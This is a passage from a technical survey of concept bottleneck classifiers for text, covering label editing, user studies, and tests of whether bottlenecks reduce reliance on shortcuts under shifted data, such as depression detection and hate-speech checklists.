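$$w(\hat c_{\text{insult}} + 2g) - 2w\,g = w\,\hat c_{\text{insult}}$$

The list of weights now makes the moderator look as if it favours comments that name groups, but it treats them like any others. Deleting the group label because it looks like a bad reason would remove the correction and make the moderator harsher on those comments.

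Testing the decision layer is therefore safer than relying on its weights. Knab and colleagues point out that the design lets developers separate errors in detecting labels from faulty reasoning over correct ones. To do this, developers supply the true labels and look at the decisions. They can also make up combinations that never occurred in the data. With three hard labels, they can test all eight combinations. Twenty labels have more than a million, but a developer can still vary one condition while holding the others fixed, as in the dedicated test sets for the welfare benefit. Such sets are hard to write as text, but the decision layer takes a row of numbers. A developer can check whether it would leave up a threat that contains no insult and names no group by entering 0 for insult, 1 for threat and 0 for "names a group".

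## What people can learn and correct by using the labels

A user who corrects a label and a developer who feeds the decision layer made-up values both change the numbers the decision depends on and see what happens. Supporters of the design expect this to help people understand a classifier and fix its mistakes, but few studies have tested either benefit with real users, and even fewer have done so with text.

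### What an edit proves

Suppose the moderator's insult detector responds only to group names. It gives "Norwick fans arrive at noon" 0.9 for insult, 0 for threat and 0.9 for "names a group". The score is $-2 + 2.7 + 0 + 0.9 = 1.6$, so the moderator removes the comment. If a user sets the insult label to 0, the score falls to $-1.1$ and the comment stays up. The edit proves that the decision layer used the insult score, even though the detector was responding to a group name and not to an insult.

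When the decision layer is a weighted sum, changing label $j$ from $\hat c_j$ to a new value $v$ changes the score by

$$\Delta s = w_j\,(v - \hat c_j)$$

Neither the text nor the label's name appears in this formula. If a developer renamed the label "insult" to "mentions the weather", every edit would have the same effect. Users can't learn anything from such an edit that they couldn't calculate from the scores and weights, although it saves them the arithmetic.

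Replacing predicted labels with true ones across many texts is a stronger test. If the decisions improve, the decision layer is probably using the labels roughly as their names suggest. But the replacement discards the detector's output, so this test can't show what evidence the detector relied on.

### Corrections in simulation

Koh and colleagues ran this test on their image classifiers, using a program in place of a radiologist or birdwatcher. The program replaced a label's predicted value with the annotated one and recomputed the decision.

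On the knee x-rays, where grades run from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten labels reduced the average error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The benefit depended on the training scheme. Before correction, the independently trained model was slightly worse than the other two (an error of 0.435 compared with 0.418). After the program corrected all ten labels, the independently trained model was the best of the three, as one would expect from a decision layer trained on true labels.

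When joint training gave the labels a low weight ($\lambda = 0.01$), supplying the true labels slightly increased the error on the x-rays instead of reducing it. The decision layer therefore can't have been using each score as a measure of the label it was named after.

How much corrections helped also depended on the decision layer. Corrections helped less when Koh and colleagues replaced their small neural network with a weighted sum, the easiest decision layer to read, even though the two versions had been about equally accurate beforehand. The researchers could not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the grading rule, like the distance condition of the welfare benefit, isn't a weighted sum of the true labels.

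For the birds, the program corrected related labels together, such as all those for wing colour, and only if the part was visible in the photograph. It had to correct several groups before accuracy rose much, partly because it chose them in random order. Corrections didn't help the jointly trained model, which had come closest to the end-to-end classifier in accuracy. They did help when the model passed on probabilities instead of logits, but that change raised its error before any correction from 19.9 to 22.4 percent. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because they are based on the assumptions that experts never misidentify a label and that all birds of a species look alike.

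### Corrections on unfamiliar inputs

People are most likely to need to correct a model's labels when its inputs are unlike its training data. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested corrections on such inputs by adding random specks to photographs. Correcting every label brought a plain bottleneck's accuracy on the speckled photographs up to the level for clean ones, but models with a side channel stayed well below that level.

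Correcting the labels does not change the side channel's score, $r(x)$. Suppose a moderator with a side channel is used on a site with unfamiliar slang, and $r(x)$ is 3 for a harmless greeting. Even if a user sets all three labels to 0, the total score is still $-2 + 3 = 1$, which means "toxic". Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this *leakage poisoning*.

Removing the side channel would lower accuracy when the list of labels is incomplete. As a compromise, the researchers reduce the side information for a label when the detector is unsure about it. They multiply that information by $1 - H(\hat p)$, where $H$ is the entropy in bits of the label's predicted probability $\hat p$. This keeps 92 percent of the side information at a probability of 0.99, but only 3 percent at 0.6.

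On clean pictures, the resulting model was about as accurate as a leading model with an ordinary side channel. On speckled pictures, it responded much better to corrections, though it didn't always recover its full accuracy. The method relies on detectors being less certain about unfamiliar inputs, as they were in these experiments. A text detector that confidently misclassified new slang as an insult would leave its part of the side channel open. Users also can't correct a label they can't judge, for instance because they don't know the slang either.

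### Units named after training

Ranjbar and colleagues tested edits on text, with a model whose intermediate units are unnamed during training. Their Gated Concept Adapters take the internal vectors from every layer of a language model as input. At each layer, a small network turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a few dozen numbers. Learned gates between 0 and 1 then reduce the numbers that don't matter for that token, and a weighted average over the tokens gives one set of numbers per layer. The version for emotions has 56 units at each of 12 layers, or 672 in total.

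The score for category $k$ is

$$o_k = b_k + \sum_{\ell}\sum_{j} a_{k,\ell}\; c_{\ell j}\; w_{k j}$$

where $c_{\ell j}$ is the value of unit $j$ at layer $\ell$, $w_{kj}$ is its weight, and $a_{k,\ell}$ is the share of attention that category $k$ gives to that layer. Each product is a unit's *support* for the category. The language model's own layers work as usual, so only the final decision has to go through the units.

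Ranjbar and colleagues tested whether the decision uses the units by setting the ten with the most support to zero and recomputing the probability of the category (*targeted ablation*). For comparison, they removed ten units at random (*random ablation*). For the comment "Lol! But I love your last name though", targeted ablation lowered the probability of "amusement" from 0.87 to 0.11. The table gives the average drops in percentage points. The first four rows are for GoEmotions, a dataset of short comments annotated with 28 emotion categories, and the last is for toxic comments.

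| Model | Targeted | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, emotions | 28.3 | 0.1 |
| Same units, without the loss terms for few and distinct units | 37.1 | 0.3 |
| Units at the last layer only, without those terms | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| Full method on a frozen, already fine-tuned classifier | 46.7 | 0.3 |
| Full method, toxicity | 34.7 | 0.3 |

Most of the contrast follows from how the test works. Removing ten of the 672 units at random should take away about 1.5 percent of the summed support on average, while the targeted units are the ten whose removal should lower the score most. Almost any model that adds up many contributions would therefore show a large difference, whatever its units represent.

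The control models support this reading. On emotions, the models without the extra loss terms show larger drops than the full method, although those terms are meant to make the units easier to interpret. On news topics the order reverses, and targeted and random ablation differ by 39.5 points for the full method and 4.9 without the terms. Ranjbar and colleagues say that ablation tests whether the decision relies on the chosen units, but doesn't prove that each unit is a clean concept or that concepts people can understand account for the whole prediction.

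Two language models propose a name for each unit from the phrases that activate it, and a third chooses between them. A separate automated audit of 100 units per task then checked whether the evidence supported the names. By its strict standard, it accepted 65 percent for emotions, 68 percent for news and 62 percent for toxicity. One rejected unit was named "Politics", although its main evidence included "knee", "Champions League" and "Manchester United". A user who switched off this unit would see some decisions change and might conclude that politics had influenced them. No people took part in the audit, so it is unclear how many accepted names would satisfy a human reader.

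The units also reduce accuracy somewhat. On emotions, the average F1 over all 28 categories fell from 0.523 for an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa to 0.459. The drop was largest for rare emotions, averaging 0.124 for categories with fewer than 100 test examples, compared with 0.029 for the two most common categories. The model without the extra loss terms scored 0.451, so the drop seems to come from the bottleneck before the decision rather than from training the units to be readable. Starting from a fine-tuned classifier and freezing it recovered most of the drop, with an F1 of 0.509. On toxicity, the F1 for the main category fell only from 0.716 to 0.708.

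### Reducing sensitivity to identity terms

Ranjbar and colleagues note that a bottleneck isn't automatically less biased, because its units can still encode mentions of identity. They tried to reduce this effect in the toxicity model without retraining it. They froze everything and learned one factor $g_j$ for each unit's contribution, plus a small shift $\Delta b$:

$$o = b + \Delta b + \sum_j \tilde c_j\, w_j\, g_j$$

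Here $\tilde c_j$ is the unit's value after combining the layers. The factors start near 1. Training adjusts them to reduce false alarms on comments that mention identities and to keep the score steady when one identity term replaces another, while preserving the original predictions where possible.

The average change in toxicity score from swapping identity terms fell from 0.448 to 0.236. The chance that the model scored a harmless comment mentioning an identity as more toxic than a toxic comment without one fell from 9.6 to 6.6 percent. But the chance that it scored a toxic comment mentioning an identity as less toxic than a harmless comment without one rose from 3.0 to 4.9 percent. The F1 for toxicity fell from 0.708 to 0.698. A site that wants to protect these groups from abuse might not accept this tradeoff.

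The experiment shows that adjusting a small set of numbers can change the model's behaviour. It doesn't show that readable labels helped, because nobody used the units' names to choose the factors. Showing an advantage over end-to-end classifiers would also require learning such factors for an ordinary classifier's internal vector, and the researchers report no such comparison.

### People deciding with the labels

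In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) report the largest test with real users. They asked 363 people to judge whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 others to tell two species of sparrow apart in photographs. Each person judged ten items. The model, a plain bottleneck with independent training, was right on eight.

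The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first had no support, the second saw only the model's decision, the third also saw which of six labels the model had detected, and the fourth could also change those labels and see the decision update. The email labels included "time pressure" and "reply request". The table shows the percentage of items that participants judged correctly.

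| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Decision only | 81 | 79 |
| Decision and labels | 83 | 82 |
| Decision and editable labels | 83 | 83 |

On emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than alone, but the differences among the three were too small to be reliable. The labels did seem to help on emails the model got wrong. People who could see but not edit the labels judged 68 percent of those emails correctly, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the decision. That difference was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.047$).

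Editing the labels did not measurably improve participants' accuracy on emails. Participants changed 22 percent of the labels that disagreed with the annotations and 9 percent of those that agreed, so they were more likely to edit the labels that needed it. Yet they were right 82 percent of the time when they edited a label and 83 percent when they didn't. More than a third of participants never edited a label.

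Editing worked better on sparrows than on emails. People changed 33 percent of the wrong labels and only 5 percent of the right ones. They were right on 88 percent of the items where they edited something, compared with 79 percent of the others. With people who never edited left out, the group with editable labels scored 86 percent, significantly more than the 79 percent for the group that saw only the decision. This may be because people who choose to edit are more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because leaving out people who never edited made no difference on emails.

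They conclude that labels help most when people find the task difficult and can check the labels easily. That is plausible, since whether an email applies "time pressure" is more debatable than whether a bird has a striped chest. But the two studies also differ in how familiar the task is and in whether it uses text or images, so they can't show which difference mattered. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), a reanalysis of earlier experiments with text, fits the conclusion about difficulty. It found that explanations of sentiment decisions added almost nothing to people's own judgement, while explanations of decisions about deceptive text added somewhat more.

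In both studies, participants who edited labels rated the model lower on whether it could outperform a novice than participants who saw only its decisions did. The model was right on 80 percent of these items, while unaided people were right on 76 percent in one study and 73 percent in the other, so it outperformed them slightly. Seeing wrong labels may have made people underrate the model's decisions.

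The people who saw only the decision used the same bottleneck with its labels hidden, so the studies measure the effect of showing the labels. They don't compare a bottleneck with a more accurate end-to-end classifier or with one that highlights important words.

### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its decisions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* for ECO-Concept, a text bottleneck that learns 20 labels without annotations. During training, a language model tries to summarise the passages that activate each label and to recognise the label in new texts. The training favours labels for which this works.

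Twenty-four people guessed the model's decisions on beer reviews and news articles, first without explanations and then with them. The table compares the percentage of correct guesses for ECO-Concept and Cockatiel, a method that extracts concepts from a trained end-to-end classifier.

| Explanation | Beer reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 70.8 |
| Cockatiel | 96.7 | 83.3 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3 | 86.7 |

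Both kinds of explanation helped, but the study used only 20 texts per dataset and three people per question. The bottleneck's lead over Cockatiel was one answer out of 60 for beer reviews and two out of 60 for news. Participants could also see how much each label contributed to each category while they were guessing, so they may have got the answer from those contributions without learning anything that would help them with the next text. The human studies of Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models had workers rate labels and explanations but didn't ask them to predict a decision.

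A stricter design removes the explanation before the test. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) had people study classifiers that detect fake hotel reviews, a task on which people are right only about 60 percent of the time. One classifier was a weighted sum over words, with weights as easy to read as those of a simple decision layer, though it isn't a bottleneck classifier. Participants who had seen the weights guessed 54.5 percent of its later decisions correctly, compared with 53.1 percent for those who hadn't, which is no real difference.

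The weights helped more with a second task, in which participants edited reviews to make the classifier less confident without changing what the reviews said about the stay. After the weights were removed, people who had seen them lowered its confidence by 8.9 points on average, compared with 5.9 for those who hadn't. People who know that a few words matter can apparently lower the classifier's confidence even if they can't predict its decision.

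Language models are a poor substitute for human participants in such studies. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a classifier's decisions from explanations of it. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70 percent with no explanation and no examples, and explanations added little. The language models seem to have mostly solved the classification task themselves. When the researchers hid the names of the categories, the best "explanation" just named the predicted category. A leaky label such as "overall restaurant quality" would also do well in this test, because it too gives away the decision.

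### Comparison with explanations computed afterwards

Explanations of finished end-to-end classifiers have helped people in some tests but not in others. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five methods and found none that clearly helped people predict both a classifier's decisions on new texts and how its decisions would change when a text changed. Arora and colleagues found that highlighting important words in individual reviews didn't help people manipulate BERT. People did manipulate BERT more effectively when they saw the weights of a weighted sum over words that had been trained to imitate it. A readable summary of the whole model can therefore help even if the model itself isn't readable.

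*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes people who were distracted by a language model's convincing explanation of one answer when they tried to predict the next. Readable label names carry the same risk if the scores don't match what the names mean.

Training a network on the labels makes it better at detecting them. When Koh and colleagues predicted the bird labels from the internal numbers of an end-to-end network, they got 9 percent wrong, compared with 3 percent for a bottleneck. On the x-rays, the correlation between predicted and true labels was 0.72 for the end-to-end network and 0.84 for the bottleneck. These results are for images and for networks from 2020, but they compare the two approaches directly.

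The other demonstrated advantage is that users can correct the decision. A user of an end-to-end comment moderator can delete a word and run the comment again, but the Norwick comment that quotes a football song has no word that should be removed. With a plain bottleneck, correcting the threat label was enough to correct the decision.

The idea that this control leads people to better decisions about text is still an assumption, and in the email study the control made no measurable difference. In the text experiments described here, the only evidence that bottleneck labels teach people more about a classifier than a good explanation computed afterwards is three answers out of 120. None of these experiments tested whether people who read the labels notice that a text classifier relies on a shortcut.

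## Whether bottlenecks reduce reliance on shortcuts: tests on changed data

Researchers can check whether a model relies on a shortcut, without reading its labels, by testing it on data in which the shortcut no longer holds. If a bottleneck keeps shortcuts out of the decision, a bottleneck classifier should score higher on such a *shifted test* than an end-to-end classifier trained on the same texts. Researchers have published few such tests for text, and the results are mixed.

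### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs a known, or at least likely, shortcut and test data that change it. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) tests ways of locating concepts inside language models. In its training data, the setting a text comes from strongly predicts the text's category. Its test data weaken, remove or reverse that link but keep the share of each category the same. Otherwise, a score could change simply because toxic comments had become rarer.

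Average accuracy can hide a shortcut, so researchers often report worst-group accuracy. The earlier insult detector that looked only for group names was 90 percent accurate, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) divides the CivilComments dataset into four groups by whether a comment is toxic and whether it contains the suspected shortcut. For the language inference dataset MNLI, the suspected shortcut is a negation word, which tends to appear with contradictions.

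The end-to-end model in the comparison should use the same training data and the same encoder (the pretrained network that turns text into vectors) as the bottleneck classifier. Even then, the bottleneck classifier restricts what information can reach the decision, and it usually learns from label annotations that the end-to-end model isn't trained on. Researchers can separate these two effects by keeping the label detectors but adding a side channel that lets other information reach the decision. If the advantage disappears, the restriction was responsible for it. A multi-task model would also help, because it learns from the same label annotations but doesn't have to base its decision on them.

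The models' scores on the shifted test matter more than how far the scores drop, because a model that guesses at random shows no drop.

### Nine symptoms and three datasets

The clearest such experiment on text comes from Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022). In *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, they built a bottleneck classifier around the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that clinicians use to screen for depression. Its nine questions cover symptoms such as low mood, poor sleep, fatigue and thoughts of self-harm. The classifier uses a Reddit user's first 400 posts to decide whether the user is depressed.

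Each symptom has its own detector, a small network on top of BERT's vectors. To get training data without annotating posts by hand, the researchers wrote search patterns such as "can't sleep" and treated a matching post as a positive example unless it seemed cheerful, hypothetical, negated or about someone else. The negative examples included posts that mentioned sleep without matching a pattern, and positive examples with "I" changed to "she". In this sequential training, the researchers then froze the detectors and trained a decision network on their scores, so the depression categories never influenced the detectors.

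The three datasets all come from Reddit but differ in how their users were chosen. RSDD contains about 9,000 users who reported a diagnosis and 107,000 matched controls, and excludes posts from mental-health forums. eRisk contains 214 users who reported a diagnosis and 1,493 controls, and includes such posts. TRT takes its 6,805 depressed users from a depression forum and its 57,155 controls from AskReddit, a forum for general questions. This creates a likely shortcut, because a model trained on TRT could learn the topics and style of those two forums instead of signs of depression.

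The end-to-end model passes BERT's vectors directly to the same kind of decision network. A third model loosens the bottleneck with one free unit, which gives each post a tenth score learned from the depression categories.

Each cell in the table gives F1 and then AUC. Only F1 depends on the model's cutoff. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen depressed user above a randomly chosen control, so guessing gives 0.5.

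| Trained on | Tested on | Nine symptom scores | Symptom scores and a free unit | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRT | TRT | 0.64 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.95 | 0.82 / 0.98 |
| TRT | RSDD | 0.35 / 0.78 | 0.21 / 0.59 | 0.22 / 0.66 |
| TRT | eRisk | 0.41 / 0.85 | 0.40 / 0.80 | 0.15 / 0.84 |
| RSDD | RSDD | 0.47 / 0.85 | 0.55 / 0.86 | 0.53 / 0.86 |
| RSDD | eRisk | 0.43 / 0.80 | 0.49 / 0.81 | 0.44 / 0.84 |
| RSDD | TRT | 0.46 / 0.82 | 0.49 / 0.82 | 0.47 / 0.82 |
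| eRisk | eRisk | 0.54 / 0.87 | 0.73 / 0.94 | 0.71 / 0.95 |
| eRisk | RSDD | 0.38 / 0.81 | 0.35 / 0.79 | 0.36 / 0.81 |
| eRisk | TRT | 0.56 / 0.90 | 0.54 / 0.84 | 0.50 / 0.83 |

BERT does better than the symptom scores whenever the training and test users come from the same dataset. On TRT, its F1 is 0.82, compared with 0.64 for the symptom scores. But when the models trained on TRT are tested on RSDD, the symptom scores reach an F1 of 0.35 and an AUC of 0.78, while BERT falls to 0.22 and 0.66. If about 8 percent of the test users are depressed, as in RSDD as a whole, a model that flagged everyone would get an F1 of 0.14, not far below BERT's.

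The advantage depends on the training data. Across the six transfers between datasets, the symptom scores average an F1 of 0.43, compared with 0.36 for BERT. Most of that difference comes from the two transfers that start from TRT. Over the other four, the symptom scores average 0.46 and BERT 0.44. From RSDD to eRisk, BERT is slightly ahead in F1 and clearly ahead in AUC (0.84 to 0.80). This pattern fits the idea that the bottleneck helps when the training data contain a strong shortcut, because RSDD's matched controls should leave fewer accidental differences between the groups than TRT's AskReddit users do.

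The largest difference in F1 also overstates the advantage of using symptom scores. When trained on TRT and tested on eRisk, the symptom-score model has an F1 of 0.41 and BERT has 0.15, but they rank users almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.84. BERT's F1 is low mostly because its cutoff is in the wrong place, and a developer could probably fix much of that with a small number of annotated eRisk users. A new cutoff would help much less from TRT to RSDD, where BERT's ranking is also much worse.

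### Separating the bottleneck from the extra training data

Unlike BERT, the symptom detectors were trained mainly on posts from 127 mental-health forums. When Nguyen and colleagues left these posts out, the detectors' own F1 fell by nearly 0.23 on average. Some of the improvement on changed data could therefore come from the additional mental-health writing rather than the bottleneck.

The results with the free unit suggest that the extra forum data isn't the whole explanation. The model with this unit has the same nine detectors, trained on the same forum posts, plus a single number learned freely from TRT. Yet in the transfer from TRT to RSDD, adding the unit lowers F1 from 0.35 to 0.21 and AUC from 0.78 to 0.59, which is below BERT's AUC.

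A much simpler model points to the same conclusion. It has no trained detectors and only counts how often the search patterns match a user's posts, and it also gets an F1 of 0.35 from TRT to RSDD. However, the patterns reflect their writers' knowledge of depression, which BERT didn't have either.

It is less clear whether the readable labels protect the model. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a version that passes on the detectors' internal vectors instead of their nine scores. These vectors can carry much information that the symptom names don't cover, so this version is hardly a bottleneck of readable labels. Across the six transfers, it does about as well as the version that uses scores, with an average F1 of 0.43 and an average AUC of 0.83. Both versions keep the detectors frozen, whereas the free unit learns from the depression categories. The protection may therefore come from not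 training the features on those categories, rather than from basing the decision on nine readable numbers.

Two further controls would help show how much the symptoms contribute to transfer. One is an end-to-end BERT model first trained on the same forum posts, and the other is a set of frozen detectors for unrelated topics such as sport or cooking. If the unrelated detectors transferred equally well relative to their accuracy on the original dataset, the symptoms would explain little of the transfer.

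The free unit can also help. When the model is trained on RSDD, the unit raises F1 from 0.43 to 0.49 on eRisk and from 0.46 to 0.49 on TRT. It seems to have learned a real sign of depression that the nine symptoms miss. A free unit learns whatever predicts the category, so its effect on new data depends on what the training data contained.

The researchers didn't manipulate any shortcut directly. The datasets differ in their forums, their topics and how they identify depressed users, so we can't tell from the scores which difference misled BERT. The researchers offer suggestive evidence from only one user, a depressed person from eRisk whom all the models trained on TRT identified correctly. The symptom model relied most on posts about low self-esteem and wanting life to end. BERT and the model with the free unit relied most on posts about loneliness and life after college, which may have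 distinguished the two forums in TRT without being good signs of depression.

The displayed reasons can also lose more accuracy on new data than the decisions do. *PAT* (2026), which introduces another symptom-based depression detector, reports that people checked the detector's explanations for 100 depressed users from each of two datasets. The highest-ranked symptom appeared in the user's posts in 90.0 percent of cases on SWDD but only 61.1 percent on eRisk.

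### Birds on changed backgrounds

The experiment that most directly manipulates a shortcut uses images. Koh and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each of the 200 species always appeared on its own kind of background, so a black-billed cuckoo might always be on a forest path. For the test, the researchers shuffled the backgrounds, so the cuckoo might appear in a coffee shop.

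| Model | Species misidentified | Labels predicted wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 62.7% | – |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 48.2% | 6.9% |
| Bottleneck, sequential training | 49.6% | 7.2% |
| Bottleneck, independent training | 48.2% | 7.2% |

When the backgrounds are changed, all three bottlenecks make far fewer mistakes than the end-to-end model, which had been the most accurate of the four on the original photographs. Joint training also loses its lead of about 4 percentage points over independent training. The extra information in its label scores, which had helped before, seems to have been of no use.

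Koh and colleagues explain the result by the fact that species share labels. A forest path points to one species in training, but birds with black wings appear in many different places, so no single place says much about wing colour. A similar calculation for a decision with two categories shows when this helps. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the decision in a share $p$ of the training examples, and a label agrees with the decision in a share $q$. If the shortcut and the label have no other connection, they agree with each other in a share

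$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.7$, this is 0.66, so the shortcut predicts the decision very well but the label much less well. With $q = 0.95$ it is 0.86, so the shortcut can help a label detector almost as much as an end-to-end classifier. Poor sleep is only weakly associated with depression, since many people who sleep badly aren't depressed. "Insult" is much closer to "toxic", so a bottleneck that uses it should benefit less from this effect.

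The protection is incomplete even for birds. If every bird of a species has the same labels, as in the researchers' other bird experiments, the background still determines every label. To use the background, a detector would have to learn a long list of places where black-winged birds appear, which is possible but harder than recognising a black wing. The detectors got about 7 percent of the labels wrong on the changed backgrounds, roughly twice the rate on ordinary photographs. Some of this increase may be because the pasted pictures are harder to recognise in general, but it is also consistent with the detectors relying partly on the background.

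The comparison doesn't include a multi-task model, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from learning the labels and how much from having to base decisions on them. On the original photographs, the multi-task model had the lowest error, misidentifying 16.2 percent of birds. Koh and colleagues warn that robustness depends on the choice of labels and on what changes in the data, and they wouldn't expect an arbitrary list of labels to help.

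Later work on images supports that warning. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compares a bottleneck with an ordinary classifier under several kinds of disturbance and varies the number of labels. Changing that number affected how robust the bottleneck appeared, but didn't give it a consistent advantage over the ordinary classifier. These disturbances weren't shortcuts from the training data, so the result is a warning about robustness in general, not a failed replication of the bird experiment.

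### Hate speech across datasets

*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive comparison for hate speech, and its results are mixed. It uses a checklist of ten yes-or-no questions based on legal definitions and platform rules, such as whether a text targets a protected group, contains a slur or expresses a wish to harm someone. A language model answers each question separately, without judging whether the text is hate speech. A decision tree, a short sequence of yes-or-no branches, makes that decision from the ten answers.

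The researchers compared the checklist with fine-tuned versions of the same eight language models, which had 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained the decision tree and the fine-tuned models on one of three datasets, then tested them on the other two and on two more test sets. The table gives the average AUC across the eight language models.

| Training data | Checklist, same dataset | Fine-tuned, same dataset | Checklist, other datasets | Fine-tuned, other datasets |
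|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| HateXplain | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Stormfront | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The checklist never has the higher average, though it comes much closer to the fine-tuned models on the other datasets. It does better on those datasets in eight of the 24 pairs that use the same language model and training data, and most of those eight involve HateXplain. The largest difference is for Mistral 24B. The fine-tuned version scored 0.924 on HateXplain but only 0.658 on the other datasets, where the checklist scored 0.901. Fine-tuned models of similar size fell much less, so the drop may come from one bad training run.

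Girón and colleagues conclude that the checklist is more robust, mainly because they divide each model's AUC on other datasets by its AUC on its own. For Mistral 7B trained on Measuring Hate Speech, this ratio is about 106 percent for the checklist (0.885 on other datasets and 0.838 on its own) and about 98 percent for the fine-tuned model (0.890 and 0.908). The fine-tuned model has the higher AUC in both settings, but its ratio is lower because its AUC on its own dataset is higher to begin with. Random guessing would also get a higher ratio than the fine-tuned model, 100 percent, because its expected AUC is 0.5 on every dataset.

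The choice of end-to-end model can also determine whether the checklist scores higher. A BERT classifier trained on Measuring Hate Speech scores 0.742 on the other datasets, far below the 0.897 of the checklist with Mistral 24B, but the fine-tuned Mistral 24B scores 0.910. Someone who compared the checklist only with BERT would credit the bottleneck with an advantage that came from the stronger language model. Even the comparison within each pair isn't perfectly matched, because the checklist uses instruction-tuned models, while fine-tuning starts from versions without instruction tuning.

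The datasets differ in how their annotators defined hate speech as well as in their shortcuts, so a drop in score doesn't always mean that a model relied on a shortcut. HateCheck is more informative because its sentences were written to expose typical mistakes, such as misreading negation or treating a quotation of hate speech as hate speech. On HateCheck, the fine-tuned model beats the checklist in 19 of the 24 pairs, loses in four and ties in one. This is evidence that asking for explicit reasons doesn't by itself remove such mistakes. This evidence applies less to the newest language models, which are far stronger than the ones in this study and would probably answer the ten questions more accurately.

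The study does not include a loosened version of the bottleneck, for example one that gives the decision layer the ten answers plus one score learned freely from the text. If this version improved results on the original dataset but worsened them elsewhere, it would reproduce the pattern from TRT to RSDD and suggest that the restriction to ten questions keeps out harmful information.

Ranjbar and colleagues report how their text bottleneck treats different groups when classifying toxic comments. The accuracy gap for the worst-off group was 18.3 percentage points, which their adjustment for identity terms reduced to 16.0. The bottleneck therefore had a large gap before the adjustment, even though its decision went entirely through the intermediate units. Both figures are for the bottleneck, so they don't show whether its initial gap was smaller than an ordinary classifier's would have been.

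### Methods that target the shortcut

Developers who suspect a shortcut can also attack it directly, without predicting any labels. *Invariant risk minimization* is the method behind the experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues described at the start. It needs training data from at least two sources in which the shortcut has different strengths. With $R^e(\Phi)$ for the average loss of the scores $\Phi$ on source $e$, and a weight $\kappa$, it minimises

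$$\sum_{e}\Big[R^{e}(\Phi) + \kappa\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}\,R^{e}(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^{2}\Big]$$

For each source, the second term tests whether multiplying all the scores by a number $w$ slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss. If it would, the scores are underconfident or overconfident for that source, and the term adds a penalty.

Suppose a word agrees with the correct category 70 percent of the time in one source and 90 percent in another. The right score for the word is the logarithm of the odds, 0.85 in the first source and 2.20 in the second. A model that relies on the word must use one score for both, say 1.39. That is too high for the first source and too low for the second, so the penalty applies to both. A feature that is equally reliable in every source doesn't have this problem, so training shifts weight onto it.

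In most of the tests behind the earlier gains of 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, the researchers had inserted the shortcut themselves. They also tested a naturally occurring link between gender and profession in short biographies. They chose ten pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, and selected training biographies so that gender pointed to the right profession 99 percent of the time in one source and 80 percent in the other. In the test biographies, gender always pointed to the wrong profession. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way got 43.4 percent right on average, and those trained with invariant risk minimization got 78.8 percent. For attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies are very similar, invariant risk minimization raised accuracy from 8.4 to 47.1 percent, which is still worse than guessing.

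Removing a shortcut is harder when it carries some meaning. The researchers inserted one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones. A strong penalty raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4 to 67.1 percent, but lowered it on reviews without an inserted name from 75.9 to 71.6 percent. Across all reviews, whether the names were helpful, misleading or absent, the penalised model did slightly worse than the ordinary one. The method also does nothing if the shortcut is equally strong in every source. These experiments trained only one layer, so results could differ when fine-tuning a whole language model.

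Ravuru and Srivastava used the surface patterns from their automated search to correct classifiers. One method, deep feature reweighting, retrains only the last layer on examples in which each pattern occurs equally often with each category. They tested it on CivilComments, with groups that each combine one of two categories with one of eight identities. The method raised BERT's accuracy on the worst group from 59.0 to 71.8 percent and lowered its average accuracy only from 92.6 to 91.0 percent. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy rose from 55.7 to 72.1 percent.

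The same method did not help against the word-overlap shortcut in natural language inference. The best results there came from a *product of experts*, which trains the classifier alongside a simple model that sees only the shortcut features. Because the simple model already accounts for what the shortcut can predict, the classifier gains less from learning the shortcut. Combined with example weighting, this approach raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4 to 65.0 percent.

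*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) describes training data in which every positive Yelp review mentions food. Its causal training method made a language model rely less on the link between food and positive reviews, and had a similar effect on film and shoe reviews.

The next table puts the main results side by side. Apart from the AUC in the first row, the figures are accuracies in percent.

| Method | Shifted test | Ordinary model | With the method |
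|---|---|---|---|
| Nine symptom scores | depression, TRT to RSDD (AUC) | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Bottleneck with bird labels, joint training | birds on shuffled backgrounds | 37.3 | 51.8 |
| Invariant risk minimization | professions with gender reversed | 43.4 | 78.8 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | toxic comments, worst group | 59.0 | 71.8 |
| Product of experts with weighting | language inference, HANS | 52.4 | 65.0 |

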